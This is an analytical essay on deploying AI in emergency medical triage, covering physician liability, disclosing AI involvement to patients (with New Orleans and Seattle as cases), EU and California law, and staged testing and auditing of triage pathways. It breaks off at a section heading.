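Medical liability usually depends on fault, so a court asks, with the help of experts, whether the physician departed from the accepted standard of care. She signed the note, and the missing fact was on her screen. But she could not have read every transcript in the time she had, and she didn't choose the time limit or how the note is written. Giorgetti and colleagues doubt that it is fair to hold a physician fully responsible when the arrangement leaves her no real control. They also warn that when a court divides liability among parties such as the physician,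 the hospital and the manufacturer, the physician may get a larger share than her part in the decision justifies. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's mistakes. It is still unclear how courts should weigh these shares. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't say who is liable when oversight fails.

Liability can also affect how physicians review an AI's output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she faces a claim for delayed diagnosis if the AI proves right. Agreeing with the AI is less work and carries less legal risk. The members of the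 public surveyed about the German KIT² project feared that doctors would defer to AI for these reasons.

A service can reduce that pressure by asking the physician for the same short reason whether she accepts or overrules the AI. It should record how long she had for each case, how many others were waiting and what was on her screen, so that a court or an internal inquiry can reconstruct the conditions she worked under. She also needs a button that returns a case unsigned when she has had no time to review it, after which another clinician phones the patient. Without that button, nobody can tell from her signature whether she checked a case or just passed it on.

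The fairest way to divide liability is by who could have prevented the error. The service controls the caseload and the vendor controls the software, so they should answer for errors that a careful physician could not have found in the time allowed. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to shift liability to institutions in this way. The physician should still answer for errors she had time to find, because otherwise she would have less reason to read carefully. Before it opens, the service has to write down how many minutes a proper review takes, so that it can tell these errors apart. It then has to count any case that got less time as unreviewed.

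## Telling patients who is treating them

Disclosure means telling patients that they are dealing with an AI, or that an AI has shaped their care. A patient who receives advice signed by a doctor can't tell whether the doctor spent nine minutes on it or twenty seconds, or whether a person asked the questions beforehand. Disclosure affects safety because patients decide what to mention, whom to believe and when to ask for somebody else based on who they think is treating them.

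### How patients come to be misled

Patients can mistake an AI for a person even when nobody lies to them, for example because the service gives the software a first name. A patient who thinks a nurse is on the phone may not mention that she is short of breath, because she expects the nurse to hear it. She also won't ask for a human, because she thinks she is already speaking to one.

Mistaking software for a person, or the reverse, can also affect what a patient admits to. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it. Mr Hale might have mentioned his sildenafil sooner to something he knew was software. But the service also has to tell him that a physician will read the chat later.

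An AI called "Dr Anna", or one that writes "our clinical team has assessed your symptoms", implies that a licensed doctor has assessed the patient. This does the most harm when the AI wrongly reassures someone. A patient who is told she has heartburn has little reason to ask a doctor if she thinks one has already assessed her, though she might still ask if she knew the diagnosis came from software.

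Putting a physician's name on advice the physician barely read is harder to recognise as deception, because the physician exists and did approve the message. But the patient believes that somebody has checked the AI's work. If the AI's note left out the patient's back pain, the patient won't mention it again, because she assumes the doctor knows.

Software can also analyse a call without the caller being told, while a human does the talking. If it misinterprets her accent and steers the dispatcher towards a slower response, she can't correct the error because she doesn't know software is interpreting her words.

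Finally, the speaker can change without the patient noticing. Suppose Dr Keller leaves a chat and the AI resumes in the same window. A patient who then types "it's a bit tight again, is that normal?" may wait for Dr Keller's reply, unaware that no human is reading the chat.

### New Orleans: an AI that answers

New Orleans has used an AI to answer some 911 calls since autumn 2023. According to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the AI takes a call only if all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash the service already knows about. It tells callers they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about that crash. Any answer except "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human. After a "yes", the AI asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have new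 information, and says that others may hang up.

Karl Fasold, who runs the agency, wanted to stop calls about rush-hour crashes from crowding out other emergency calls. A single crash brings in about 20 calls, and the AI handles 15 to 18 of them, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. Fasold also estimates that the agency is about 40% short of full staffing. He rules out wider use on 911 because an error there could kill someone, he told Axios in *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

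Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reports that the AI doesn't explicitly tell callers what it is, but that its voice is obviously not human. Most callers may realize this from the voice alone, but someone who is hard of hearing or has just been in a car crash may be less likely to. Callers will also lose this cue if the supplier installs a more natural voice.

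According to the same report, the AI answered the first two 911 calls about the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street in January 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd, before passing them to a human. For about 20 seconds, the attack was recorded as a hit-and-run. The AI is supposed to answer only calls made near a crash already logged, so this is hard to explain unless there had been an earlier crash nearby. It also contradicts the agency's spokesman, Jay Vise, who told reporters that a human would always be the first voice in violent crimes and life-threatening emergencies, which no service can guarantee if an AI answers before anyone knows what the call is about.

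Vise also says the agency audited every AI-handled call during the trial and found that all "were processed properly". IBTimes UK notes that the agency didn't define "properly".

Outside experts disagree about how much this matters. Nick Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, thinks AI can free up public resources in "very well-contained applications", and this one is especially narrow. His colleague Rob Lalka objects that a single missed case could kill someone. Mattei and Aron Culotta, who co-direct a Tulane centre on AI, know of no city policy on this.

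In August 2026, a newspaper wrongly reported that AI would replace the city's 911 operators. National media repeated the story, and worried residents called the mayor's office and City Council members. The agency then published its explanation, almost three years after the AI had started taking calls. Residents who already knew about the AI's limited role might have been slower to believe that it would replace the operators. Even so, the agency doesn't plan to announce when an AI starts answering 311, the city's non-emergency line.

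In Norfolk, Virginia, a new AI answers only the non-emergency line, and callers can ask for a person at any time, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). Humans answer all 911 calls, although software transcribes them.

### Seattle: an AI that listens

In Seattle, a human dispatcher answers the call while AI works in the background. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti has monitored the fire department's medical calls and prompted dispatchers in real time since December 2023. When the software detects a call that seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas, it shows the dispatcher a message suggesting a transfer. The department did not tell callers or the public about the software for more than two years.

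The prompts can only lower the level of response, and an AI's mistakes in that direction are harder to repair. Nurses on the line can give advice, arrange virtual care, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. But the city exempts ambulances ordered by the nurses from its arrival standards and doesn't track how long patients wait for them. In 2022, Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours after a transfer and was later found dead in her flat. Her case is evidence of the harm a wrong transfer can do, but not of an error by the AI, because the live prompts had not yet begun.

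The department adopted the system because it has a limited number of crews and wanted dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently. Assistant Chief Chris Lombard says that dispatchers keep the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Business Wire carried an announcement of the partnership with Corti in 2021, but it described software for managing call protocols, and callers are unlikely to have read it.

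Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that a patient wrongly routed out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. He also points out that people in an emergency can't take their call elsewhere. His colleague Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, says it isn't clear whether the AI is good or bad for callers, because the department has published so little. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that the department didn't address the warning before using AI on live calls. Experts have called on the department to suspend the AI until there is a public evaluation.

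The department's main defence, that dispatchers decide, doesn't settle whether callers should know. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% (the department's medical director had first put the rise at 50%). If the prompts caused even part of that increase, they changed what happened to patients. The medical director said they didn't make dispatchers more consistent. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that in September 2026 officials told a City Council committee, without immediately giving details, that the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

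The department has since planned a spoken notice for another Corti product, an app that transcribes what paramedics and patients say at the scene. Under the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews would tell patients about "a transcription technology" before starting it, and leave it off if the patient objects. This is much better than not telling patients, but the suggested wording has two faults. It doesn't mention AI, although a language model picks out the medical facts from the transcript. It also includes a promise that no information will be stored outside the official medical record, although according to the assessment, Corti's cloud stores the data until it is deleted.

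### Whether people can tell, and how they react when told

Disclosure matters more because patients cannot always recognise an AI. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023), 392 American adults read ten written answers to patients' questions, five by a clinician and five by ChatGPT. They knew about this split and earned money for telling the answers apart. They correctly identified 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the clinician's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

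People who were looking for an AI, and had a financial reason to find it, still mistook about a third of its answers for a human's. Patients in an emergency aren't looking for one, and newer models are probably harder to recognise than the early version of ChatGPT used in the study. But the participants judged single answers, and a long conversation gives more clues.

Telling patients that an AI is involved in their care may make them less willing to follow medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde gave 2,280 people descriptions of patients receiving medical advice. The advice was identical, but some participants read that it came from a physician, others from an AI, and others from a physician working with an AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when an AI was involved,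 even alongside a physician, and were less willing to follow it. Because the participants were judging invented cases, the size of the effect in a real emergency is unknown.

This loss of trust can help or harm patients, depending on the advice they doubt. A patient who doubts an AI's reassurance and phones a doctor is safer, but one who doubts "call an ambulance now" may die. Physicians wrote the service's urgent instructions, so the service can avoid part of the problem by displaying "Emergency doctors wrote this instruction" under each one.

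### Which uses of AI patients should hear about

da Costa, Pedrotti and Accorsi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Telemedicine*, want clinicians to tell patients whenever an algorithm takes part in triage, diagnosis, risk assessment or documentation. Clinicians should also be able to explain how it influenced their reasoning, and patients should be able to have a human alone review the decision, without getting worse or slower care. Imamu Tomlinson, an emergency physician who heads the healthcare company Vituity, draws the line more narrowly in Tom's Guide's *AI could transform healthcare for the better*. He would tell patients when AI influences a clinical decision, but not about every tool that works in the background.

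Tomlinson's test is the more practical one during an emergency call. Callers can do nothing useful with the knowledge that software is writing the dispatcher's notes, and a notice on the service's website can cover it. Recordings that leave the service, or that a company uses to train its models, raise separate questions of privacy law. But Tomlinson's test clearly requires telling callers about Seattle's prompts. The dispatcher should do this when transferring the call, by saying that software suggested the nurse line, that she agrees, and that the caller should speak up if this seems wrong. By then she has judged the problem to be minor, so there is time to explain.

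A review by a human alone is harder to guarantee, because a patient who refuses the AI has to wait longer when every physician is busy. The service can at least let her keep her urgency rating, so that asking for a human never moves her down the queue.

### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act covers AI that interacts directly with people. The provider, usually the company that developed the AI, must design it so that these people are informed they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(5) requires this information to be given clearly and no later than the first interaction. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone these duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

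There is an exception if a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person would find it obvious, given the circumstances, that they are dealing with an AI. New Orleans would presumably rely on this exception if it were in Europe, since its AI's voice sounds artificial. But the circumstances include a caller who is frightened or injured, and a service shouldn't rely on such a caller being observant.

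Article 26(11) would cover Seattle's arrangement, but Article 50(1) wouldn't, because the caller talks to a dispatcher. Article 26(11) requires organisations that use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for emergency triage, to inform people if the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Like the other duties for these systems, it starts in December 2027. The article doesn't specify when or how people must be informed, so services will probably argue that a web page is enough. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that harm their health, which is close to what Calo asks for.

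California regulates the message itself. The California Legislature's *Health care services* (2024), known as AB 3030, applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each communication needs a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The position of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

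| Medium | Where the disclaimer goes |
| --- | --- |
| Letter or email | Prominently at the beginning |
| Chat | On display throughout |
| Phone | Spoken at the start and at the end |
| Video | On display throughout |

The rule for chat suits emergencies well because a patient who comes back to the screen after ten minutes still sees the label. But the law doesn't name emergency dispatch centres, and it applies to what AI writes or says to a patient, so it wouldn't cover software that only prompts a dispatcher.

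A second law, the California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), or AB 489, forbids any term, letter or phrase in an AI's advertising or functions implying that its care or advice comes from a licensed human. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the licensing boards can seek a court order to stop it. The law applies to anyone who develops or deploys the AI, so it also covers a consumer chatbot that no clinic runs. Earlier laws on professional titles explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that posed as medical providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Health care professions* (2025). The new law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

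Calling an AI "Dr Anna" would therefore be illegal in California under AB 489. "Anna" alone is a less clear case, because a first name implies a person but not a licence. If a clinic runs the chat, AB 3030 addresses this by requiring the chat to be labelled as AI.

### The exemption for messages a clinician has reviewed

AB 3030 doesn't apply to a message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". This exemption is sensible because a physician who checks a draft and adopts it as her own is responsible for it, just as she would be for a letter an assistant typed. A warning could also make patients less willing to follow advice she has properly checked, as the study by Reis and colleagues suggests.

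But the law doesn't define "read and reviewed". It doesn't require a minimum review time, a look at the conversation behind the draft, or a record of the review. A physician who reads a four-line message in twenty seconds and presses "send" has arguably met the condition, even though she can't know that the AI left out the back pain. The exemption rewards services for treating physician review as a formality, which critics say it already is.

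The exemption removes both the disclaimer and the duty to explain how to reach a human. A patient may therefore receive advice that a physician signed after only a cursory check, with no phone number to call.

The effect of California's AI disclaimer law depends on how the service supervises the AI. The law exempts messages that a clinician has reviewed, and Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI* (2024) reads it as requiring that review before the message is sent. On that reading, an AI that chats with patients while a clinician checks its replies afterwards still needs the disclaimer. If a clinician signs off on the final advice, that advice is exempt, but the AI's messages about the patient's health during the chat are not. The patient could then see a disclaimer while answering questions but none on the advice, and conclude that a doctor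 had thought about her case from the beginning.

A newer California law, AB 1979, may limit the worst uses. It became law on 30 September 2026 and bars health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence. It also requires them to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). A lawyer could argue that an AI works independently if the physician approves everything within seconds, but no court has decided this yet.

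The EU has no matching exemption in Article 50(1), but it may not need one. A patient who receives a message that an AI drafted and a physician sent probably isn't interacting directly with an AI, so the article wouldn't apply. (Article 50(4) does have an exception for human review, but it concerns texts published to inform the public.)

A service can do better than either law by telling patients what happened. The message might read, "An AI drafted this from your chat. Dr Keller read the chat and approved the advice at 21:40. To reach her team, call this number." The software should add Dr Keller's name only if she opened the transcript and had at least the review time the service set in advance. Otherwise, the advice shouldn't go out under anyone's name.

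### Seconds and hang-ups

Telling patients that they are dealing with an AI takes only seconds, which weakens the strongest practical objection to disclosure, that an emergency call has no time for it. In a chat, disclosure takes no time because the label is already on the screen. On the phone, saying "This is an AI, not a person" takes two to three seconds, and offering to transfer the caller takes about three more.

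A common estimate is that someone in cardiac arrest loses 7 to 10 percentage points of their chance of survival for every minute without treatment. At that rate, a six-second delay lowers the chance of survival by up to one point. That loss is small but still matters, so the AI should ask its most urgent question before it explains how to reach a human. A long recorded statement about privacy and data use would be indefensible at the start of such a call.

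Hang-ups are a more serious worry. A frightened caller who hears "AI" may think she has reached a menu and give up. There seem to be no published figures for emergency lines. Disclosure would do net harm if the emergency patients lost to hang-ups outnumbered the missed patients who asked for a human because of it. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 contacts are emergencies, and the AI misses 15 of them at its standard setting. If disclosure made 1% of the emergency callers hang up for good, the service would lose three patients. That loss would be offset if disclosure also led one in five of the 15 missed patients to ask for a human.

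A service can recover many callers who hang up by having a dispatcher ring back at once whenever someone leaves before the AI has ruled out an emergency. It has no comparable way to recover a patient who was wrongly reassured and never knew she could ask for somebody else. If hang-ups remain common despite the call-backs, it is better to have humans answer those calls than to hide the AI, which would keep callers on the line by misleading them.

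### Scripts

These scripts are proposals, and each service has to adapt them to its own law and languages. An AI that answers the phone could open with:

> This is the emergency medical line. You're speaking with an AI, not a person. Is the patient awake and breathing normally? You can say "person" at any time to speak to one.

If the answer is "no", or there is no clear answer, the AI connects a dispatcher without another question. In a chat, a fixed bar at the top of the screen does the same job:

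> You are writing to an AI. It is not a doctor or nurse. Tap here for a person.

At the transfer to a physician, the chat announces her before she phones:

> Dr Keller, an emergency doctor, is taking over. She can see what you have written. She is about to phone you.

The wording is "can see" because Dr Keller may have read only the top line when she accepts the case. Her own first words mark the change again, for patients who missed the message:

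> This is Dr Keller. I'm a doctor. Until now you've been writing to an AI, so please tell me yourself what's wrong.

This also invites the patient to repeat any details the AI may have got wrong. On a phone call, the AI announces the transfer aloud, and that announcement can serve as the closing disclaimer California requires.

The return to the AI needs the clearest notice, because the patient has just learned to expect a doctor:

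> Dr Keller has left this chat. You are writing to an AI again, and no doctor is reading your messages. If the pressure comes back, call the emergency number. For anything else, tap "person".

The chat window should change colour at the same moment, and a voice system should use a voice that nobody could mistake for the doctor's. The AI's messages should never appear under her name or photograph.

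Some patients can't consent because they are unconscious, confused or very young. Emergency crews may generally treat an unconscious person on the assumption that he would want help. Seattle's assessment relies on this implied consent for its transcription app. The assumption is convincing for treatment and reasonable for software that supports it, but nobody can assume that an unconscious man would agree to let a company train its models on his voice. If somebody is with the patient, the dispatcher or paramedic can say:

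> He can't answer for himself, so we're going ahead with emergency care. An AI is helping us take notes. Tell me if you know he'd object.

An objection to the notes stops the software and not the treatment. Once the patient has recovered, he should get the information he missed:

> While you were unconscious, an AI took notes for the ambulance crew. Dr Keller made the treatment decisions. You can ask to see the record.

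### Checking that patients understood

A label on the screen is no proof that anybody read it. During an emergency, nobody should quiz the patient about it, so the check has to come later. The service can phone a random sample of patients the next day, or the person who called on their behalf, and ask:

- Who asked you the questions before you got advice?
- Did a doctor read your answers before you got that advice?
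- How could you have reached a person?

The first question should be open, because half of the patients who had no idea would guess correctly if they had to choose between "a person" and "an AI". The service then compares the answers with its records of who was in the conversation and who reviewed it. If 30 of 200 patients wrongly believe that a human asked the questions, the estimated share is 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

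The sample should include people who hung up, and enough older patients and speakers of other languages to analyze their answers separately. Patients who understood little of the conversation probably understood little of the notice too. For patients whose problem can wait, the service can also ask the first question in the chat, just before the advice appears, and correct a wrong answer immediately.

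The second question also tests whether the physician's signature misleads patients. If most patients believe that a doctor read their answers, but the records show that she opened only the AI's summary, the message has misled them even if everything in it was true.

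## Testing the pathway before and after it opens

A phone call the next day can show whether patients knew who was treating them. A service also has to find out whether it misses emergencies, and it should learn as much as it can about this before real patients depend on it. Five steps, each riskier for patients than the last, make this possible:

| Step | What happens | What the service must show before the next step |
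| --- | --- | --- |
| Past cases | The AI rates stored calls and chats with known outcomes | It misses no more emergencies than the staff did |
| Simulated patients | Actors and software play patients, and real dispatchers and physicians take the handovers | No missed emergency in about 300, and no alert left without a human |
| Silent running | The AI processes live contacts, but nobody treating the patient sees its output | It does as well on current patients, in every large language and age group |
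| Supervised use | The AI talks to patients while a clinician watches or approves its advice | The whole pathway misses no more emergencies than the human service did |
| Wider use | Clinicians see escalated cases and a sample of the others | The results stay within limits set in advance |

The thresholds are proposals. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a similar order for AI that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs, but adds a randomised trial before general use. In emergency care, a trial like Aachen's would fit between supervised and wider use, and would be the best way to learn whether patients do better with the AI.

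### What each step can show

Good results on past cases don't reliably predict how well an AI will perform later. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which performed much worse than expected when outsiders tested it. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical messages a month on WhatsApp. Noora's first AI did well on an initial test, so Noora began using it to flag emergencies for the nurses. On a later set of 427 messages, it found only 83 of 147 emergencies. A redesigned version, which uses a language model to extract the symptoms and fixed rules to make the decision, found 119.

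The two clinicians who labelled Noora's messages agreed on only 83% of them, so the right answer was uncertain. A service should therefore choose past cases for testing where hospital records show what the patient turned out to have.

Stored calls also contain the answers to a human's questions, so they can't show whether the AI would have asked those questions itself. Tests with simulated patients can show this. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a language model plays the patient, and raters score the AI's conversation, its advice and its SBAR summary for the clinician as well as the urgency level. The researchers checked the 40 cases for gross malfunctions before human raters scored them. That makes sense in a study of the quality of advice, but a service has to count every malfunction, because in real use it would happen to a patient. A language model may also play a more orderly patient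 than a frightened person would be, so some of the patients should be actors who contradict themselves, stop typing or describe a heart attack as indigestion.

Silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, has no formal guidelines yet, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the AI's output against the clinical facts. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a more useful case from Britain's National Health Service, where the results of silent running helped set up the software and went into its formal safety file.

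Silent running can reveal crashes, delays and missing data, but *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can't directly show any effect on workload, since nobody acts on the output. In a chat or phone service, a silent AI can listen to a dispatcher's call but can't ask its own questions, so its conversations with real patients remain untested until supervised use begins.

The service also needs a rule for cases where the silent AI flags an emergency but the human doctor is about to close the case. A clinician outside the treating team should see these disagreements immediately and be allowed to step in. This lets the AI influence some patients' care, which makes the trial data slightly less clean, but it could prevent a patient with a heart attack from being sent home.

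### Testing the AI, the physician and the handover together

A pathway can perform poorly even when each of its parts looks acceptable. Suppose that, of 300 emergencies, the AI escalates 95% (285), physicians accept 97% of those alerts in time (about 276), and they then act correctly in 95% of the accepted cases (about 263). About 37 patients would not get the right response, but a test of the AI alone would find only the 15 cases it did not escalate.

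Even this calculation is too simple, because the parts affect each other. A physician who does well on a test with many emergencies may skim alerts when only one in six is real. In Copenhagen, the software caught more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, so a test of the software alone would have suggested a clear benefit, but showing dispatchers its alerts made no significant difference.

From the simulated patients onwards, the service should therefore measure the whole route:

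| Measure | How to count it |
| --- | --- |
| Missed emergencies | Emergencies that got no urgent help in time, divided by all true emergencies |
| Time to human | The median, and the time that the slowest 5% exceed |
| Handovers never accepted | Alerts that no human accepted, divided by all alerts |
| Facts lost in transfer | Critical facts the patient gave that the next clinician didn't receive, divided by all critical facts given |
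| Overturned recommendations | Right and wrong changes, counted separately |
| Patients who can say who treated them | Patients whose answer matches the records, divided by all patients asked |

Testers have to measure time to human from the patient's first sign of danger, as identified by an independent reader of the transcript. If they measure it from the AI's alert, an AI that takes ten minutes to detect chest pressure appears as fast as one that detects it immediately.

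The timings must include alerts that nobody accepted. Suppose that of 100 alerts, physicians accept 90 within 40 seconds and five after four minutes, and nobody accepts the last five. If the service leaves out the unaccepted alerts, the longest wait appears to be four minutes, even though five patients never got a physician.

Testers can identify lost facts in a simulated case because its script lists in advance what should be passed on. Mr Hale's list would include the sildenafil and the time the pressure began. Testers check the list after each transfer because small losses accumulate. If the physician, the crew and the hospital each fail to receive 5% of what the previous party knew, about 14% is lost by the end.

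### How many cases are enough

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss in n emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is about 3/n.

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats in Boston, but the true rate of stops could still be near 3%. The chats can't be used to estimate a miss rate, because Brodeur and colleagues enrolled only patients whom staff had already judged not to need emergency care.

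To show a miss rate below 1%, a service needs about 300 true emergencies without a miss. If 3% of contacts are emergencies, that takes 10,000 contacts. Each miss raises the number:

| Misses found | Emergencies needed to show a rate below 1% | Contacts, if 3% are emergencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 474 | 15,800 |
| 2 | 630 | 21,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 25,800 |

The service has to choose the row before the test starts. Otherwise it can keep adding cases after each miss until the result looks good. The first row is also a harsh test, because a service with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of handling 300 emergencies without a miss. A good service is more likely to pass a larger test that allows two or three misses.

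The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the service's patients. Sixteen versions of one asthma attack, as in the Mount Sinai test, provide much less evidence than 16 different patients.

Utah has set numerical thresholds for relaxing physician review of an AI, though for prescription renewals rather than emergencies. The Utah Department of Commerce lets an AI from Legion renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the physician and the AI must agree on more than 98% of them. For the next 1,000, the physician reviews the requests afterwards and the threshold is 99%. After that, only a random sample is reviewed each month.

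The rule allows up to four disagreements in 250 contacts, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. That may be tolerable for renewals, but it would be dangerous in emergency triage, where 250 contacts contain only seven or eight emergencies. An AI could miss four of them, about half, and still agree with the physician 98.4% of the time. For triage, the threshold therefore has to apply to emergencies alone.

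Early results from Doctronic, the other company in Utah's programme, show that such thresholds can be hard to meet. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, well short of the 98% Legion needs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. However, none of the disagreements reported about three months into the pilot carried more than a "minor-to-moderate risk", according to a status update in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the state has since begun an independent review.

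### Results by language, age and disability

A service can miss fewer than 1% of emergencies overall and still be unsafe for a particular group. If 30 of the 300 emergencies involve people who speak a minority language, the true miss rate for that group could be almost 10% even if none of the 30 is missed.

Noora's redesigned system found 8 of 11 emergencies in Punjabi, but the 95% interval ran from 45% to 100%, which is too wide to show whether it works well in that language. Jagga and colleagues left Odia out of the comparison because its test set had only eight emergencies. The Boston results don't settle such questions either, because the study admitted only people whose primary language was English and excluded anyone whose only device was a mobile phone.

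Waiting for enough real emergencies in each group could take years, so the service should add simulated ones, for example 300 in each main language. Native speakers should write the scripts, since a script translated from English leaves out the way people describe pain in their own language. Disability needs separate effort because records often don't mention it. A deaf patient can't take Dr Keller's phone call, and someone who has lost words after an earlier stroke may answer a chat's questions wrongly. People with these disabilities should take part in the tests.

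Rehman and colleagues recommend that hospitals ask vendors for regular outside audits that break down results by language, age, disability, ethnicity and insurance. The breakdown should cover every measure in the table above, because an AI might recognise an emergency as reliably in Punjabi as in English while the Punjabi-speaking patient waits four minutes longer for a physician who speaks the language.

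### Finding the emergencies nobody saw

A service will underestimate its miss rate if it doesn't find all the emergencies its AI missed. In the example service, the AI escalates 285 emergencies and misses 15, a miss rate of 5%. If the service finds only five of the 15, it will report five misses among 290 emergencies, or 1.7%. New Orleans looked only at its own transcripts when it declared every audited call properly handled. A service that does this may never learn what happened to the caller.

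Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has a useful list of items for monthly reports, including renewals accepted and denied, agreement rates for each, and complaints. But Doctronic has to report only bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", whereas emergency services need to actively look for them.

Call-backs are the simplest method. Staff phone a random sample of patients three days after the contact and ask whether they got worse, saw another doctor or went to hospital. Suppose staff try 500 of the 8,260 patients whose cases the AI closed, reach 350, and hear of no emergency. The upper limit on the rate of missed emergencies is 3/350, or about 71 among all 8,260 patients. This limit may be too low, because some of the 150 patients who didn't answer may be in intensive care.

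Linked records cover everyone, including people who can't answer the phone. The service uses each patient's health number, or name and date of birth, to find any hospital admission or death in the following seven days. Two clinicians then read the original conversation and decide whether it contained signs of an emergency. They should read it alongside conversations of patients who stayed well, without knowing which is which, because knowing that a patient died makes them more likely to see warning signs. Some admissions will be for illnesses that began after the conversation.

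Records also have gaps. They may arrive months late or omit a patient who went to hospital in another region. Call-backs catch some of these patients, as well as those who were seriously ill but never sought help again. A service needs both methods, and before it opens it needs a legal basis for linking the data.

Nurses' corrections may not reveal all of Noora's errors. Since June 2026, its redesigned system has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms and did not report more missed emergencies than before. But 38% of the flags were false on the test set, so nurses probably leave many false alarms unmarked and may do the same with missed emergencies. If the system catches 81% of emergencies, as it did in the test, it has missed about 4,000 to 5,500. Nurses answer the messages themselves, so they may have recognised most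 of these. Jagga and colleagues plan to check the accuracy of the nurses' corrections, and a randomised trial of the whole chatbot is still to come.

### Drills for outages and surges

With 10,000 contacts a week and 15 minutes per chat, about 15 chats are open at any moment, and perhaps 45 on a busy evening. If the AI fails on such an evening and two physicians take over at 8 minutes per patient, the last patient waits three hours. If five dispatchers and nurses instead spend one minute per patient on a few red-flag questions, they reach all 45 in nine minutes. A drill shows whether they can do this, whether the phone numbers are correct, and whether staff know where the list is.

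The first drills should use simulated patients on a separate copy of the system. Later, the service can switch off the real AI at a quiet hour with extra staff present. It should rehearse different failures:

- The AI stops completely.
- Each reply takes 40 seconds, so patients start to leave.
- The chat works but the alerts don't arrive, and the AI keeps telling patients that help is coming.
- The program that watches for failures fails.

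In a surge drill, simulated patients arrive at the rate of the busiest recorded hour, then at twice that rate. The testers raise the load until the slowest 5% of handovers exceed the time limit. That load is the service's real capacity, and extra staff should be on their way before demand reaches it.

### Retesting after an update

A new model version is a new system, even if the vendor calls it an improvement. Under TRIPOD-LLM, the reporting guideline that Weilnhammer and colleagues followed, researchers should name the model version and report performance again after any update. A service can require the same of its vendor by contract, along with advance notice of every change and a way to return to the old version.

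Before an update, the service should run the old and new versions of the AI on the same stored and simulated emergencies, including every one the service has ever missed. Clinicians must read each case that only the new version misses before anybody installs it, because a lower total can hide new errors. For example, if the old version misses 10 of 300 cases, the new one could catch eight of those but miss six others, for a total of 8. The service should also add fresh cases each time, since developers learn to pass a test they have seen. As a last test, the new version should run beside the old one for a short period without affecting care.

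Changes to instructions and rules also need a retest. Noora used to run a full evaluation whenever it changed the model's prompt, which was slow and costly. Clinicians can now edit the fixed rules themselves, and have added 48 without a full evaluation. New rules can cause regressions, although Jagga and colleagues say they don't. For instance, they propose narrowing a rule that flags any prolonged bleeding after birth, and a rule that is too narrow could miss a haemorrhage. Because the rules are ordinary code, rerunning them on the symptoms already extracted from thousands of old messages would cost almost nothing.

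### When to switch the AI off

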